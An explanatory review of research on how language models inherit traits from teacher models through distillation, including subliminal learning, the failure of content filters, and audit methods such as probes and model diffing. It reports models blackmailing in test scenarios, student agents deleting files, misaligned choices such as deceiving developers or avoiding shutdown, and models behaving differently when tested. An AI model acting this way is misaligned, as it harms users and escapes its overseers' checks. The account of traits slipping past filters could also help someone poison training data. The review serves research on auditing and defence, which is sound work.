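# Data audits and model audits for detecting inherited behaviours in language models

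## Inherited behaviours and the places an auditor can look

An inherited behaviour is a disposition that a language model acquires by training on another model's outputs. It may be useful or harmful, and it can be passed on without anyone intending it. Developers can try to prevent a harmful behaviour by removing the training text that shows it, but several experiments have found that the behaviour can survive this filtering. Auditors therefore have to decide where else to look and how many resources to commit there.

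### How one model comes to learn from another

A language model is a neural network made of many layers of small, connected processing units. The strengths of the connections are the model's weights, and training adjusts them. As the network processes a text, it computes a set of numbers at each layer, called activations, which vary from text to text while the weights stay the same.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train such a network in stages. In pretraining, they train it for weeks or months on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled way of answering people. Post-training then teaches it how to answer. Its methods include supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example prompts and responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs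 and penalises bad ones.

People are slow and expensive at writing responses for SFT, while a capable model can produce thousands in an afternoon. In distillation, the developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and stronger. This can save a lot of money. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning a student with the outputs of its reasoning model R1, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and other researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it spreads abilities quickly, even from models whose weights are secret. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) found that its advantage shrinks as the supply of training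 data grows.

Some evidence suggests that much of a model's character comes from SFT. In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, researchers trained the pretrained versions of two Gemini models on the Gemini SFT data alone, then compared them with the production models. The two sets scored very similarly on tests of misaligned choices, refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The researchers warn against extending this result to other model families or to future Gemini models. Where it does hold, the SFT data is a sensible place to start an audit.

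### Three routes from teacher to student

The most familiar way for a student model to inherit a trait is by training on examples that openly show it. If a teacher model lies about some subject, its answers to questions on that subject put lies into the dataset, and the student copies them. An attentive reader can find these examples, and so can a second language model with the right instructions. Content filtering, which removes examples whose visible text shows or mentions the unwanted trait, suits this case well.

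A student model can also pick up a trait from milder or related behaviour in its training data. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* lists this among its possible explanations for "hereditary traits", its term for traits that pass from teacher to student in ordinary distillation. On this account, mild instances stay in the data because they are hard to detect, and the student generalises from them to stronger ones. The related behaviour need not resemble the trait. In the team's experiments, a tendency to blackmail in one contrived test scenario passed to the student along with responses in which the teacher was playing a role, which someone searching for blackmail would have no reason to flag.

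One route needs no visible relation between the examples and the trait. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, named this subliminal learning and showed it with teachers that wrote only sequences of numbers. In their experiments it happened only when teacher and student had the same base model, or base models that behaved alike. An auditor can therefore largely rule out this route when the student comes from another model family, but the student could still inherit traits through the other two.

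In practice, whether data seems related to a trait depends on what the auditor already knows. Role-play looked unrelated to blackmail until an experiment linked them. An auditor who sees no link between a dataset and a trait therefore has little evidence that none exists.

Students can also inherit behaviours when the teacher isn't malicious and the task isn't suspicious. In *Imprinting* (2026), students that learned an ordinary task from a teacher also moved towards that teacher's attitude to harm. Compared with students of a neutral teacher, those of a harm-avoiding teacher ended up more cautious and those of a harm-accepting teacher less cautious.

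### One training run

Arthur Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026) describes a small distillation run. The teacher was Gemma-3-27b-it, an open Google model that tends to write distressed text when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. For about $3, Conmy had it answer 20,000 prompts drawn in the same proportions as the SFT data of Olmo 3, another open model.

A judge model then scored each prompt and response for negative emotion, and Conmy dropped the 1,011 items that scored 1 out of 10 or higher. Conmy fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base for one pass on the remaining 19,000 or so, which cost about $30. Qwen comes from a different model family, which mostly rules out subliminal learning.

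Conmy then put the student through conversations in which the user repeatedly rejects its answers, with a judge scoring the most negative passage of each turn from 0 to 10. The student averaged 0.68. Its nonzero scores were mostly ones and twos, far milder than the teacher's distress, but its average was clearly higher than that of a comparison student with a Llama model as its teacher. Conmy also tried a stricter filter that removed every item flagged by any of several judge passes, 1,988 in total. The average fell only to 0.63, within the variation between repeated training runs. Of the 977 items that only the stricter filter removed, 93% had never scored above 2 out of 10 on any pass. Most of what carried the trait was apparently in text that the judges considered harmless.

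However, a student model does not always inherit its teacher's behaviour. A newer Gemma model blackmailed in nearly every trial of a standard test scenario, but when Conmy distilled it into the same Qwen base model, the student blackmailed in 0–1% of trials.

### Where an auditor can act

A run like this has five possible points of intervention, which require different kinds of access. The usual terms for access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "black-box" for the ability to send inputs to a system and study the outputs, and "white-box" for full access to weights and activations, including the ability to fine-tune. It adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the developer built the system, including its training data.

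| Audit point | What the auditor needs | Must the auditor name the trait first? |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | Black-box access to the teacher, and a record of which model wrote the data | Yes, in order to choose tests |
| The training data | The dataset itself; for some methods, also a model to score it with | Yes for content filtering, no for some newer methods |
| The student's behaviour | Black-box access to the student | Mostly yes |
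| The student's internals | White-box access, or at least activations | Yes for probes |
| The student before and after training | Both versions, usually white-box | No |

Auditors can easily overlook the teacher. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a study of traits that pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, concludes that content filtering appears insufficient, but that testing the teacher directly and tracking provenance (which models and sources produced a dataset) may still work. But a teacher's score only roughly predicts its student's. Testing the blackmailing Gemma would have raised a false alarm about a Qwen student that turned out clean. A teacher's score can also understate the student's behaviour. In some of Google DeepMind's runs, the student blackmailed more often than its teacher.

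A data audit is attractive because it happens before any money is spent on training. A content filter can only look for what someone has specified, but newer methods try to remove that limit. For example, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a way to find subliminal signals in a dataset without knowing in advance which trait they carry. Some training leaves little data to inspect. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies corrections, so there are no teacher-written answers to read. *Imprinting* found that even then the student picked up the teacher's disposition.

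Testing the finished student can reveal a trait regardless of how the student acquired it, but the tester has to think of the trait and of a situation that brings it out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that some models recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is hard to notice from outputs alone.

An auditor can look inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to detect a named property, using labelled examples of texts with and without it. A good score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model acts on it. To test whether it does, the auditor can add a steering vector to the activations, which is a direction in activation space meant to push the model towards a behaviour. If the model's behaviour shifts as intended, the direction has some causal role.

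Model diffing compares the student with an earlier version of itself to find what training changed. In Conmy's run, the earlier version was the Qwen base model. An auditor can use model diffing without first suspecting a particular behaviour. Most methods need the activations of both versions, but Barez and colleagues also describe one that needs only their answers, in which another language model groups and summarises the differences.

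Outside auditors rarely get to choose among these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expects higher levels of assurance to require access to weights or activations, or permission to fine-tune, all of which developers restrict. Charnock (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, notes that the European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and proposes three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. These levels suit evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities, but they suit data auditors poorly, because data auditors need a lot of information and hardly any access to the model.

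### What a filter's error rates mean

Two numbers describe how well any of these audits works. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, of which 200 are bad, a filter might flag 180 of the bad examples and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Its true positive rate, the share of bad examples it flags, is 180/200, or 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless examples it flags by mistake, is 490/9,800, or 5%. This is a good filter, but it leaves 20 bad examples in the dataset, and nearly three quarters of what it removes is harmless because harmless examples are so common.

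Now suppose the filter flags 5% of the bad examples and 5% of the harmless ones. It removes 10 bad and 490 harmless. The dataset was 2% bad to begin with, the discarded pile is 2% bad (10 of 500), and what remains is also 2% bad (190 of 9,500). Throwing away one example in twenty at random would have done as well. The general rule is that

odds that a flagged item is bad = odds before the audit × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate).

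For the good filter, the last factor is 18, so the odds rise from 1:49 to 18:49. When the two rates are equal, the factor is 1 and a flag carries no information. A developer who reports only that the filter removed 500 suspicious examples has not ruled out that the rates are equal.

How well a filter works depends on what counts as a bad example. Conmy's judge may have been excellent at finding text that expresses distress, but the filter evidently did much worse at finding the text that causes distress in the student, which is what matters. If the examples that carry a trait read just like the ones that do not, a filter based on the text will flag both at the same rate. In those cases, better judges and stricter thresholds cannot make content filtering work.

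The same two rates apply to model audits, but each item inspected is a whole model, which makes the rates harder to estimate. A researcher can check a filter against thousands of examples, whereas building even fifty models with known hidden traits takes substantial work.

### What to add, and how much

Content filtering takes little effort and removes openly bad examples, so few developers would want to drop it. But it cannot be sufficient, because at least one of the three routes leaves nothing in the text to filter. Which other checks should accompany it remains an open question.

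*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far access to the model, the number of queries and computing power can substitute for one another in an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks while varying all three resources. For estimating a classifier's unfairness between groups, queries and computing power mattered more than access. For catching a developer who passes off false responses as the model's own, access was decisive. For detecting lies by large language models, access to the first hidden layer gave most of the improvement, and deeper access added little. On kinds of lies that the auditor had not trained on, more access sometimes failed to help, but more computing power still did. None of these tasks involves an inherited behaviour, so the measured trade-offs do not carry over, but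 the results make it doubtful that getting the deepest access is always the most useful way to strengthen an audit.

A developer or regulator who already has a content filter needs to know which further audit would catch the most inherited behaviours that the filter misses, for a given budget, level of access and tolerable number of false alarms. The audit could examine the teacher, the data, the student or the change in the student. The developer or regulator also needs to know when additional money would be better spent on examining a different one of these.

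## Controlled experiments on content filtering

Content filtering works well for keeping knowledge out of a model. When researchers removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data, the model learned little about the subject and was slow to learn it later. Dispositions are harder to filter out. In several experiments, student models acquired a teacher model's disposition from data in which keyword lists and judge models detected almost no trace of it.

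### Removing knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could prevent them from acquiring knowledge related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The filter had two stages. A keyword search first approved every document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious ones, which covered more than 90% of the corpus. A small classifier then screened the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search had not approved, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

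On the harder of two tests of biothreat knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. When the researchers fine-tuned them on the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training, more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards could withstand. However, the filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

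*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a smaller effect from filtering out content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy, with no significant loss elsewhere.

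Their comparison of filters suggests that a classifier's test scores can be a poor guide to how well it filters pretraining data. On their labelled examples, a large model with written instructions narrowly beat a much smaller fine-tuned one. But when they used the large model as a second step after the small one, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the labelled examples, which a language model had written, were too unlike real pretraining documents.

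Filters can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out tokens about medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, token filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute about 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. A difference might be expected partly because models learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents.

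### Why dispositions are harder to remove

A model can learn a laboratory procedure only if the training data contains it, or enough pieces to work it out. Relatively few documents contain either, and they use recognisable words. Once a filter has removed them, the rest of the corpus is unlikely to supply the missing information.

A disposition depends less on particular documents than knowledge of specific facts does. A model can already flatter a user or delete a file. Training changes how readily it does so, and many ordinary texts could each shift that a little. O'Brien and colleagues use a similar distinction to explain a puzzle in earlier research. Filtering out biothreat text gave lasting protection, but models trained on data filtered to remove toxic text were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. They speculate that a model may need some exposure to bad behaviour in training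 to avoid it, but has no such need for precise scientific facts.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used models of the same size to test directly whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly. Their filter removed 9.3% of pretraining documents, including general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals of intelligent machines, both factual and fictional. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

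The unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Filtering helped, but more than two thirds of the misaligned choices remained. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed a similar share of documents and reduced some knowledge scores to chance. The two tests use different scales, so the comparison is only rough.

Adding documents worked much better than removing them. When Tice and colleagues left the corpus unfiltered and added about 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, the misalignment rate fell to 9%. Synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly raised it to 51%, but had no effect on a second set of questions about scenarios the documents did not cover. After all the models went through the same post-training, however, the model trained on these negative documents was less misaligned than the model trained on the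 unfiltered corpus alone. Because each run was expensive, the researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be chance. Still, the results do not suggest that bad behaviour decreases in proportion to the amount of bad text.

In all this work, the unwanted material was visible in the text, but it may not be when a teacher model writes the data.

### Owls in number sequences

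*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described the experiments, which *Nature* published in April 2026. In each experiment, the researchers started with a single model and made a teacher from it. For simple traits, they used a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) to tell the model that it loved, for example, owls or a certain kind of tree. To make a misaligned teacher, they fine-tuned the model on insecure code, which earlier research had found can make a model misaligned in general.

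The teacher then produced one narrow kind of data: number sequences, computer code, or step-by-step reasoning on maths problems. The researchers used filters suited to each kind. For number sequences, a strict format check removed any answer containing anything other than numbers and punctuation. If the teacher was misaligned, the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They kept reasoning only if it reached the correct answer and showed no misalignment. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining data, without the system prompt about owls.

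Fine-tuning on thousands of number sequences could itself change a model's favourite animal, regardless of the teacher's preference for owls. The researchers therefore trained a control student on numbers that the same model generated without the owl system prompt. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. Training on code also transferred preferences. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers to open-ended questions, despite training only on filtered numbers or on correct, harmless-looking reasoning. Control students trained on the reasoning of aligned teachers did not become misaligned.

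Cloud and colleagues then searched the data for the traits. They asked language models to classify the examples, and they tried in-context learning, in which a model sees the examples in its prompt instead of training on them. Neither method detected the traits reliably. The researchers also read many examples themselves and saw no sign of the traits.

The need for a shared base model is better evidence that the text had no hidden meaning. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student built on Qwen2.5. If the meaning of the sequences had conveyed a love of owls, another capable model should have been able to learn it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point. These results fit a theorem by Cloud and colleagues, which assumes that teacher and student start from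 the same weights.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* reports that animal preferences passed to the student in all eight of its new fine-tuning tasks, so the effect is not limited to number sequences.

### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* tested ordinary English, because few developers train a chatbot on lists of numbers. The researchers gave a GPT-4.1 nano teacher a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal, then told it to faithfully paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. A judge model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1. The researchers dropped any that scored 0.95 or lower or contained words connected with the animal. They then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples and asked it each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times.

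Students of the teacher assigned a preference for dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher with no assigned preference. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and only two or three points for elephants and wolves. There was no significant effect for owls.

In a second version, the sentences insulted the animal. The dolphin-loving teacher had to paraphrase claims that dolphins are vicious or ugly, and the filter kept only paraphrases that preserved the insult. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. For eagles, the rise was 12.8 points, slightly more than with unrelated sentences. A filter that searched this data for praise of dolphins would find insults instead.

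When the neutral teacher paraphrased the same insults, its student chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the model before training. The insults seem to have had little effect on preferences, perhaps because paraphrasing a sentence is a mechanical task. The experiment therefore shows that hostile text does not automatically cancel the signal, but it leaves open whether the signal would persist in text that actually persuades the student.

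### Agents that delete files

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied actions rather than preferences. The trait was a readiness to delete things, and the models were agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. The researchers made the teacher by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response, such as removing a spam account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as recording test results in a log. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, including "delete" and "prune", and trained the student on the rest.

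The experiment tested the student model on 100 ambiguous tasks. In one, the model could delete a suspicious file or take a reversible action instead. In the single-turn test, it only wrote a plan. In the multi-turn test, its actions took effect in a simulated system, and it could first look up information without penalty.

One of the study's control students learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. Another learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible counterpart.

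| Model | Chose a destructive action first, single-turn | Chose a destructive action first, multi-turn | Multi-turn episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

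Nearly half of the single-turn effect appears even with the random-task teacher, which had no preference for deletion. Dang and colleagues explain that all the teachers wrote very brief plans, so all the students learned to commit immediately to one action, which was sometimes destructive. Once the agents could investigate first, both control students fell back to nearly the original model's rate of destructive first actions, but the student of the deleting teacher did not. Its 20-point margin over the reversible-action control is a better estimate of what it inherited than its margin over the original model, which would overstate the effect.

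The results also varied widely, with three training runs of the same single-turn experiment giving rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. An auditor who tested only the second student would have thought the problem fairly minor. Students nearly always complied when the prompt explicitly forbade destruction. A teacher that was destructive only when a trigger phrase was present did not pass the trait on, but it had learned the trait only weakly.

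An experiment on more realistic computer tasks gave much weaker evidence. The trait was a habit of giving every user full permissions on a file. The student did this first in 2 of 26 cases and the original model never did, but a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

### Were the filters too weak?

A sceptic could say that these experiments show only that the filters were bad. Keyword lists miss synonyms and judge models miss hints, so a better filter might have caught whatever carried the trait.

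This objection is weak for the number experiments. The format check allowed no words that could carry a hint, and removing a few ominous numbers did not stop the misalignment from being passed on. A sceptic would also need to explain why the supposed hints worked on GPT-4.1 nano but not on Qwen2.5.

The objection is more plausible for English text, where a paraphrase can be slightly warmer than the original without anyone noticing. In the paraphrase study, a second judge model rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. Among the flagged paraphrases of insults, seven had softened or reversed an insult to dolphins, about 0.3% of the accepted examples checked, and two had done so for eagles. These seem too few to account for a rise of 18 points. However, no person checked a sample of all the accepted paraphrases, so a bias too faint for either judge model to detect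 remains possible.

Dang and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by telling a larger language model to flag any plan that hinted at disposing of anything, and to flag it if in doubt. In a small check, the model caught all five destructive plans that contained none of the filtered keywords, and passed all three harmless ones. It removed one of the 1,200 plans across the three runs. The students trained on the remaining plans chose destruction first in 41.8% of trials on average, against 35.5% before. Removing that one plan moved one student from 8.8% to 27.8%, which mostly shows how unstable the training was. The higher average therefore does not mean that the stricter filter made things worse.

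A simple classifier that only counted words could perfectly separate the deleting teacher's filtered plans from the original model's. The difference was mostly style, since the teacher wrote about 9 to 14 words per plan and the original model about 65. But the control teachers wrote in the same clipped style, and their students stayed close to normal in the multi-turn test. An auditor could therefore have seen that the dataset was unusual without learning anything about deletion. The deleting teacher's filtered plans also used less consequential tools, on average, than the reversible-action teacher's, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious.

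Dang and colleagues also suggest that the filter itself may create a signal. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans, but almost none of the control teachers'. In one run, plans survived for only 22 of the 60 prompts. The remaining plans were each harmless, but the student might have learned from the pattern of which ones remained, since that depended on where the teacher had proposed deletions. If so, a stricter filter of the same kind could strengthen the signal, and inspecting individual examples would not reveal it. The evidence for this is weak. Students tended to be more destructive when less data had survived, but the correlation could be due to chance, and teachers with a stronger trait also lost more data. The effect persisted in larger models of 14 and 32 billion weights, where the filter kept most of the plans, so heavy selection cannot be the whole explanation.

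These filters would probably have failed even with a better analysis of the text. A data audit can instead estimate each example's influence on the trained model, but Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that filtering on these estimates works only inconsistently.

### From owls to harmful traits

Liking owls is a harmless and very simple trait. Nature Asia notes that Cloud and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for research on more complex traits. A model's favourite animal may also change with almost any training, whereas developers work hard to make models refuse to cause harm. Results with owls might therefore exaggerate the danger.

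The misaligned students in Cloud and colleagues' experiments are already evidence against this. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in more detail in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give harmful advice or critiques about medicine or sport. The resulting teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time. These teachers then answered harmless prompts on a wide range of subjects, and a judge model removed misaligned answers, using a stricter threshold than the researchers later used to evaluate the students.

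Students trained on the remaining answers gave misaligned responses 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the model before training. When the teachers answered maths problems instead, the students' rate was 25.6%, even with more than six times as many examples per pass. Some of the difference between the two groups of students could come from mildly bad advice that the judge missed, since maths solutions have far less room for it. The maths result is therefore cleaner evidence of transfer without visible content, and it is still nearly four times the original model's rate. However, the comparison is with the original model rather than a student of a harmless teacher, and the agent experiments showed that this choice can matter a lot.

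Askin and colleagues also tested two methods in which the teacher supplies probabilities for each token instead of only finished text. In one, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers. Training this way on the broad prompts produced a misalignment rate of 67.2%, higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. In a related experiment with another model, the researchers removed the student's misaligned answers, about 15–20% of the total, before it could learn from them, and it ended up just as misaligned. This suggests that the misalignment did not depend on the teacher rewarding occasional harmful answers.

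In the other method, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and someone else can write the text. The researchers used the reference solutions from a maths dataset, and students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. A content filter has nothing to remove here, because the text consists of correct answers written by someone else and the teacher supplies only the probabilities.

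The most serious challenge to this line of work comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, in which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the number experiments with different training methods. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Animal preferences passed to Qwen2.5-7B students most strongly at intermediate ranks, more weakly at very low and very high ranks, and not at all when the researchers trained all the model's weights.

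The effect also depended on the system prompt. Students trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under Qwen's default system prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time under that prompt, at the best rank. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. An auditor who tested these students without the default prompt would have seen little sign of the preference.

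Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA. This seems right for the animal preferences they tested, but it is less clear whether it holds more widely. Cloud and colleagues found their strongest effects in OpenAI models, which they fine-tuned through a service that does not disclose its method. Askin's and Dang's groups both used LoRA, so we cannot tell from their results whether harmful traits would also disappear when a developer trains all the weights. Large developers often train all the weights, but LoRA is popular with everyone else, so even an artefact of LoRA could affect many models.

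Successful transmission of one trait also predicts little about another. Owl preferences rose by 48 points with number sequences in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, but showed no significant effect with paraphrases. Dolphin preferences showed the strongest effect with paraphrases, but none in Nief and colleagues' number experiments. If researchers cannot yet predict which animal a student will prefer, developers have little basis for assuming that a particular harmful trait will or will not pass to a student until someone has tested it.

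## Theories of how harmless-looking data carries a trait

An auditor who had a theory of how traits pass from teacher to student could decide which datasets to distrust without running a separate experiment on each one. Researchers have proposed several such theories since 2025. The theories conflict on important points, but according to most of them, the signal lies in how the data relates to a particular model, so a person can't see it by reading the text.

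### One small step towards the teacher

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, works in small steps. Each step measures the model's error (its loss), finds the small change to the weights that would reduce it fastest, and makes that change. Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough step on any output of a teacher moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. They assume that:

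- teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀;
- the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step on some loss L, which is low when the trait is present;
- the student then takes one small gradient step that brings its outputs closer to the teacher's, on any inputs at all.

The argument is short if the student's loss is the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Write the teacher's weights as θ₀ + εd, where d is the direction in which L falls fastest and ε is a small number. For a given input, let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. To shrink that difference, the student's step changes its weights in the direction εJᵀJd. The dot product with d shows how far this step goes the teacher's way:

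d · εJᵀJd = ε‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves against d, and a small enough step does not raise L (ignoring terms much smaller than the step). The product is zero only if the teacher's new weights leave its output on that input unchanged.

Suppose a teacher and a student model both compute ax + by, with the weights a and b starting at 0. Learning a trait moves both of the teacher's weights to 1. The student is then trained only on the input x = 1, y = 0, for which the teacher outputs 1. This training raises the student's a and leaves its b unchanged, so the student copies part of the teacher's change from an input that may have nothing to do with the trait.

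Cloud and colleagues illustrated the theorem with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the ten, but this training also changes the spare outputs because all the outputs share the same inner layers. The student starts with the same weights the teacher had before training, and learns only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Although the student is never trained on digit images or labels, it recognised digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

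The theorem covers only one step of training, which in practice takes thousands. After the first step the student's weights are no longer θ₀, and the proof does not guarantee that later steps also favour the trait. Kitkana and Arora measured the agreement between the student's gradient and the trait's gradient throughout training. It was positive at 78% of steps but tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When they removed this small aligned component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. So in this network a slight but persistent bias was enough to teach most of a skill. Removing that bias required labelled digits, which amounts to knowing the trait in advance. A less demanding remedy, holding the student close to its original behaviour early in training,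 lowered accuracy only to 49%.

When teacher and student start from different weights, the student's J differs from the teacher's, so the formula no longer contains a square and the product can have either sign. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect transfer between different base models, but it does not rule it out.

Where the assumptions hold, a content filter has nothing to detect, because the proof does not depend on what the inputs are about. Provenance records are then more useful than the text.

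### Tokens that rise together

If a list of numbers can carry a preference for owls, some numbers in it must be more or less common than they would otherwise be. *Token Entanglement in Subliminal Learning* (Zur et al., 2025) proposes an explanation. To choose each token, a language model compares an internal vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. There are far more tokens than dimensions in these vectors, so the stored vectors overlap, and raising the probability of one token also raises the probability of some unrelated ones. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) gives "owl" and "087" as an example of such a pair. On this account, a teacher model that prefers owls writes "087" slightly more often, the student model learns to do the same, and this makes "owl" more likely when someone asks it about animals.

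Schrodi and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026), left the entangled tokens out of training and the preference still passed to the student. An auditor who used the base model to work out which numbers go with which traits, then counted those numbers in the data, could therefore miss an inherited preference. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), report that a student trained to love cats never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal. If training had merely made the word "cat" more likely, it should turn up in answers to that question too.

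Entanglement probably still contributes to the transfer. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested this by replacing a token's stored vector with others that overlapped more or less with their neighbours. No signal passed when there was no overlap, and the signal generally grew with the overlap. In number sequences like those of Cloud and colleagues, entanglement was a cause but not the main one. It is also awkward to measure, because some models store a number such as 087 as one token and others as several. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) examines this complication.

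Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal instead to divergence tokens, the few positions in the data where teachers with different biases would have chosen different next tokens. At most positions, a teacher biased towards owls and one biased towards cats would write the same digit, so the student picks up neither preference there. Nief and colleagues report that excluding the divergence tokens from training eliminated the effect. The signal would then occupy only a small part of a dataset, but an auditor could not find it by reading the data alone, because that requires knowing what another teacher would have written. Blank and colleagues object that locating the signal does not explain how it turns into a preference for owls.

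### A direction in the activations

Most of the teachers in the owl experiments had a system prompt and unchanged weights, so the theorem's derivation does not directly apply to them. Blank and colleagues offer an account that covers these teachers. A system prompt about owls shifts the model's activations, and they found that the average shift works as a steering vector. This vector changes what the model says about animals, but it also slightly changes everything else the model writes, including numbers. A student trained to predict those numbers can reduce its error by adding a similar vector to its own activations, which then also affects its answers about animals.

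Blank and colleagues tested the vector's role in both the teacher and the student. When they removed the vector from the teacher's activations but kept the system prompt, the teacher's numbers transmitted almost none of the trait. Numbers from a teacher with the vector and no system prompt did transmit it. In the trained student, cancelling the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the trait. Some of the trait remained, which suggests, as the researchers acknowledge, that the vector is only part of the explanation.

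Their account also partly predicts which animals a student will prefer. For each of 16 animals, they measured how strongly the vector alone could make the original model name it. In Qwen2.5-7B, this correlated with how well the preference passed to students (ρ = 0.75), and the four animals for which the vector had no effect (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not transfer. An auditor with the base model and a list of feared traits could therefore rank the traits by how likely they are to transfer before looking at any data. The ranking can be wrong for traits that transfer slowly, as with peacocks, which had a strong vector but transferred only after ten passes through the data instead of two.

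This theory also accounts for differences between models. A vector for owls has roughly the same effect on sentences about owls in any model, but its effect on numbers depends on arbitrary details of that model's weights. Filtering removes the sentences and leaves the numbers. Blank and colleagues' predictions of Qwen's numbers got worse when they steered OLMo, another open model, with OLMo's own vectors for the same traits.

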